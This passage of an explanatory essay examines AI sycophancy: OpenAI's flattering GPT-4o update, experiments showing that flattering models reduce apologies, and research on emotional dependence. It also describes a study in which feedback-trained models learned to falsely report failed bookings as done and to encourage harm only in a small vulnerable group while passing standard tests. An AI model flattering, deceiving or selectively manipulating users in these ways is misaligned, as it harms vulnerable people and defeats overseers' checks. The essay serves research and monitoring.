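But the testing before the full release had not worked. Users in the small A/B test liked the new version, and OpenAI released it because of their response, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It found the problem only after the update had gone to everyone, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

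The correction was also unusually easy. The flattery was so crude that users complained at once, and OpenAI had a good older version to restore. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. Those promises matter more than the rollback, because milder flattery would not have embarrassed the company so quickly.

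### What sycophancy does to people

The milder kind is common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, across 11,587 prompts. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts, although the forum had judged against the writer in all of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature.

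The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. For a randomly chosen half, the model endorsed their conduct about as often as commercial assistants do, and for the rest it disapproved. On a seven-point scale, the first group felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

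Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Half of the people who had talked to the flattering model apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 75% of the rest. If the same gap held for 1,000 real disputes, about 250 people would leave out an apology or admission of fault that they would otherwise have made. The harm would be diffuse, because nobody reading one of these letters could tell why it was missing. A routine A/B test would show the flattering model as an improvement, because its users were happier and more likely to return.

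The experiment measured intentions more than conduct, because the letters and ratings came right after one chat. It compared an approving model with a disapproving one, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model persuading people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Strangers' verdicts on Reddit can also be wrong, though the result held when the researchers used other human judges.

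Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a later experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One agreed with them, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The default model had much the same effects as the agreeable one, so the agreeable chatbot resembles what people already use.

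#### Weeks instead of minutes

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer. Its five preregistered studies covered 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, and one ran for three weeks with a sample chosen to represent the US population. Sycophantic answers made participants feel good each time, but did not make them more open to being wrong or more connected to others, as support from friends typically does. The repeated conversations also changed how people approached their close relationships. Three weeks is still short compared with the years over which people use an assistant.

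OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection, without any person reading them. They also collected 4,076 survey replies from users of ChatGPT's voice mode and ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days under different settings.

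Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral, practical way, and a small group produced a large share of the emotional conversations. Roughly the heaviest tenth of users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt less socially connected. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial's paper, which found no significant effect of the settings researchers assigned. Heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use.

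As in the research on teenagers, the direction of cause is unclear, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show how using it compares with not using it. Participants had about 32 conversations each in four weeks, which may be too few to change anyone's social life. Still, the study shows that a company can measure such effects and publish what it finds, which Facebook avoided with Project Mercury.

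User complaints are a weak check on sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many ChatGPT users considered flattery irritating rather than harmful, and that about 1.4% of the discussion it examined concerned addiction. These findings support the view that the alarm is exaggerated, but users who notice flattery are probably the least likely to believe it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

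### Training that finds the vulnerable

A model could also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. They started with safety-trained models and repeated the cycle of conversations, votes and retraining.

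The results depended on what the simulated users rewarded. When users rated the chatbot highly for supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to a drug, it learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed and users marked down any mention of an error, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

In the most worrying test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

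An invented example shows why averages fail here. If 2% of users are vulnerable in this way and 1% of their chats touch on the dangerous subject, one chat in 5,000 goes wrong. An auditor who read 1,000 random chats would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one such chat.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, the chatbot did better on the standard tests but remained harmful in practice. When they had a second model remove bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

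All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, not what any company's assistant does. It is also somewhat reassuring about paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it and so can learn only what pleases raters on average. A user who votes on their own conversation has already told the model a lot about themselves, so the model can learn to tailor its behavior to users like them.

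### Do the differences protect users?

An advertising company earns more from each extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly fee does not, and long conversations cost it money to run, but it still needs customers to renew. If a subscriber renews with probability $q$ each month, the expected subscription lasts $1/(1-q)$ months. At $20 a month, raising $q$ from 90% to 92% raises expected revenue per subscriber from $200 to $250, so even a small gain in renewals from flattery would be valuable. Subscriptions already offer only partial protection from the advertising incentive, because most ChatGPT users do not pay, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States.

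Students in the experiments by Bursztyn and his co-authors stayed on TikTok because their friends did. People can change AI assistants without persuading anyone else, although they may lose what the old one remembered about them. Competition should therefore make a company lose users if its assistant gives answers they can see are bad. It does little to reduce flattery, because users prefer it. According to Stanford (2026), all 11 models in the Science study, from seven competing developers, affirmed users more often than people did.

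Cheng and colleagues tested those models by sending them prompts, which nobody can do with a platform's private exposure logs. Outsiders can repeat the test on every new version and spot a change within days. This is an advantage over feeds, and it makes sycophancy one of the easier failures to monitor. But the test covers only what a model says to a stranger. A researcher's fresh account has no memory of the user, just as the early YouTube test accounts had no viewing history, and the harm that Williams and colleagues produced depended on who was asking.

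Most of an assistant's influence on a user comes through that user's own chats, so an individual-level test captures more of an assistant's effect than of a feed's. But those chats are private, and relatives may learn what a chatbot said only after something terrible has happened.

Lawsuits over chatbots came much sooner than lawsuits over social media feeds. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. They alleged that ChatGPT's design had encouraged him to depend on it, and OpenAI denied responsibility. By contrast, the states' joint suit against Meta came about 13 years after Facebook introduced EdgeRank. Plaintiffs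 may also find Section 230 less of an obstacle, because a chatbot's answers are not another user's posts.

The corrections so far resemble the early ones for social media. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 and agreed to settle the Setzer case in January 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the same month, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. The ban and the law change access or the interface rather than what developers train their models to maximise, although families can sue under the law.

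### What would show which path AI is taking

| What to watch | Would suggest the feeds' path | Would suggest a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of users in the wrong, measured with the same prompts on each new model | It stays near 51% or rises while developers report better user ratings | It falls and stays low without a scandal to prompt it |
| Releases | Good A/B results keep outweighing testers' doubts | A developer delays a model that users like because it fails a sycophancy test |
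| Research on long use | Courts or leaks reveal it years later | Developers publish it, including bad results, within months |
| Corrections | Mostly age limits, reminders and parental controls | Developers reduce the weight of approval in training and accept fewer return visits |
| Income | Advertising grows and teams get targets for daily use | Payment depends mainly on work the assistant completes |

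Some of these would be ambiguous on their own. Endorsement rates could fall because developers train on the published prompts, so researchers would need to keep some prompts secret. A developer may delay a release more out of fear of lawsuits than because of the test. Age limits may be sensible whether or not the training changes.

Technical difficulty would be a poor excuse for correcting AI assistants as slowly as social media feeds. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, a single instruction not to simply agree cut the answers that endorsed users' delusions by 73.8%. It is harder to learn whether a less agreeable assistant leaves people better off over a year, and whether they keep using it.

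A developer could test how training on approval affects users by randomly assigning consenting adults to either the default assistant or a version trained with less weight on approval, then asking both groups every few months about their friendships, their judgement and their reliance on the assistant. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 6,400 people in each group. Together, the two groups would equal roughly one in 39,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week when the flattering update reached them.
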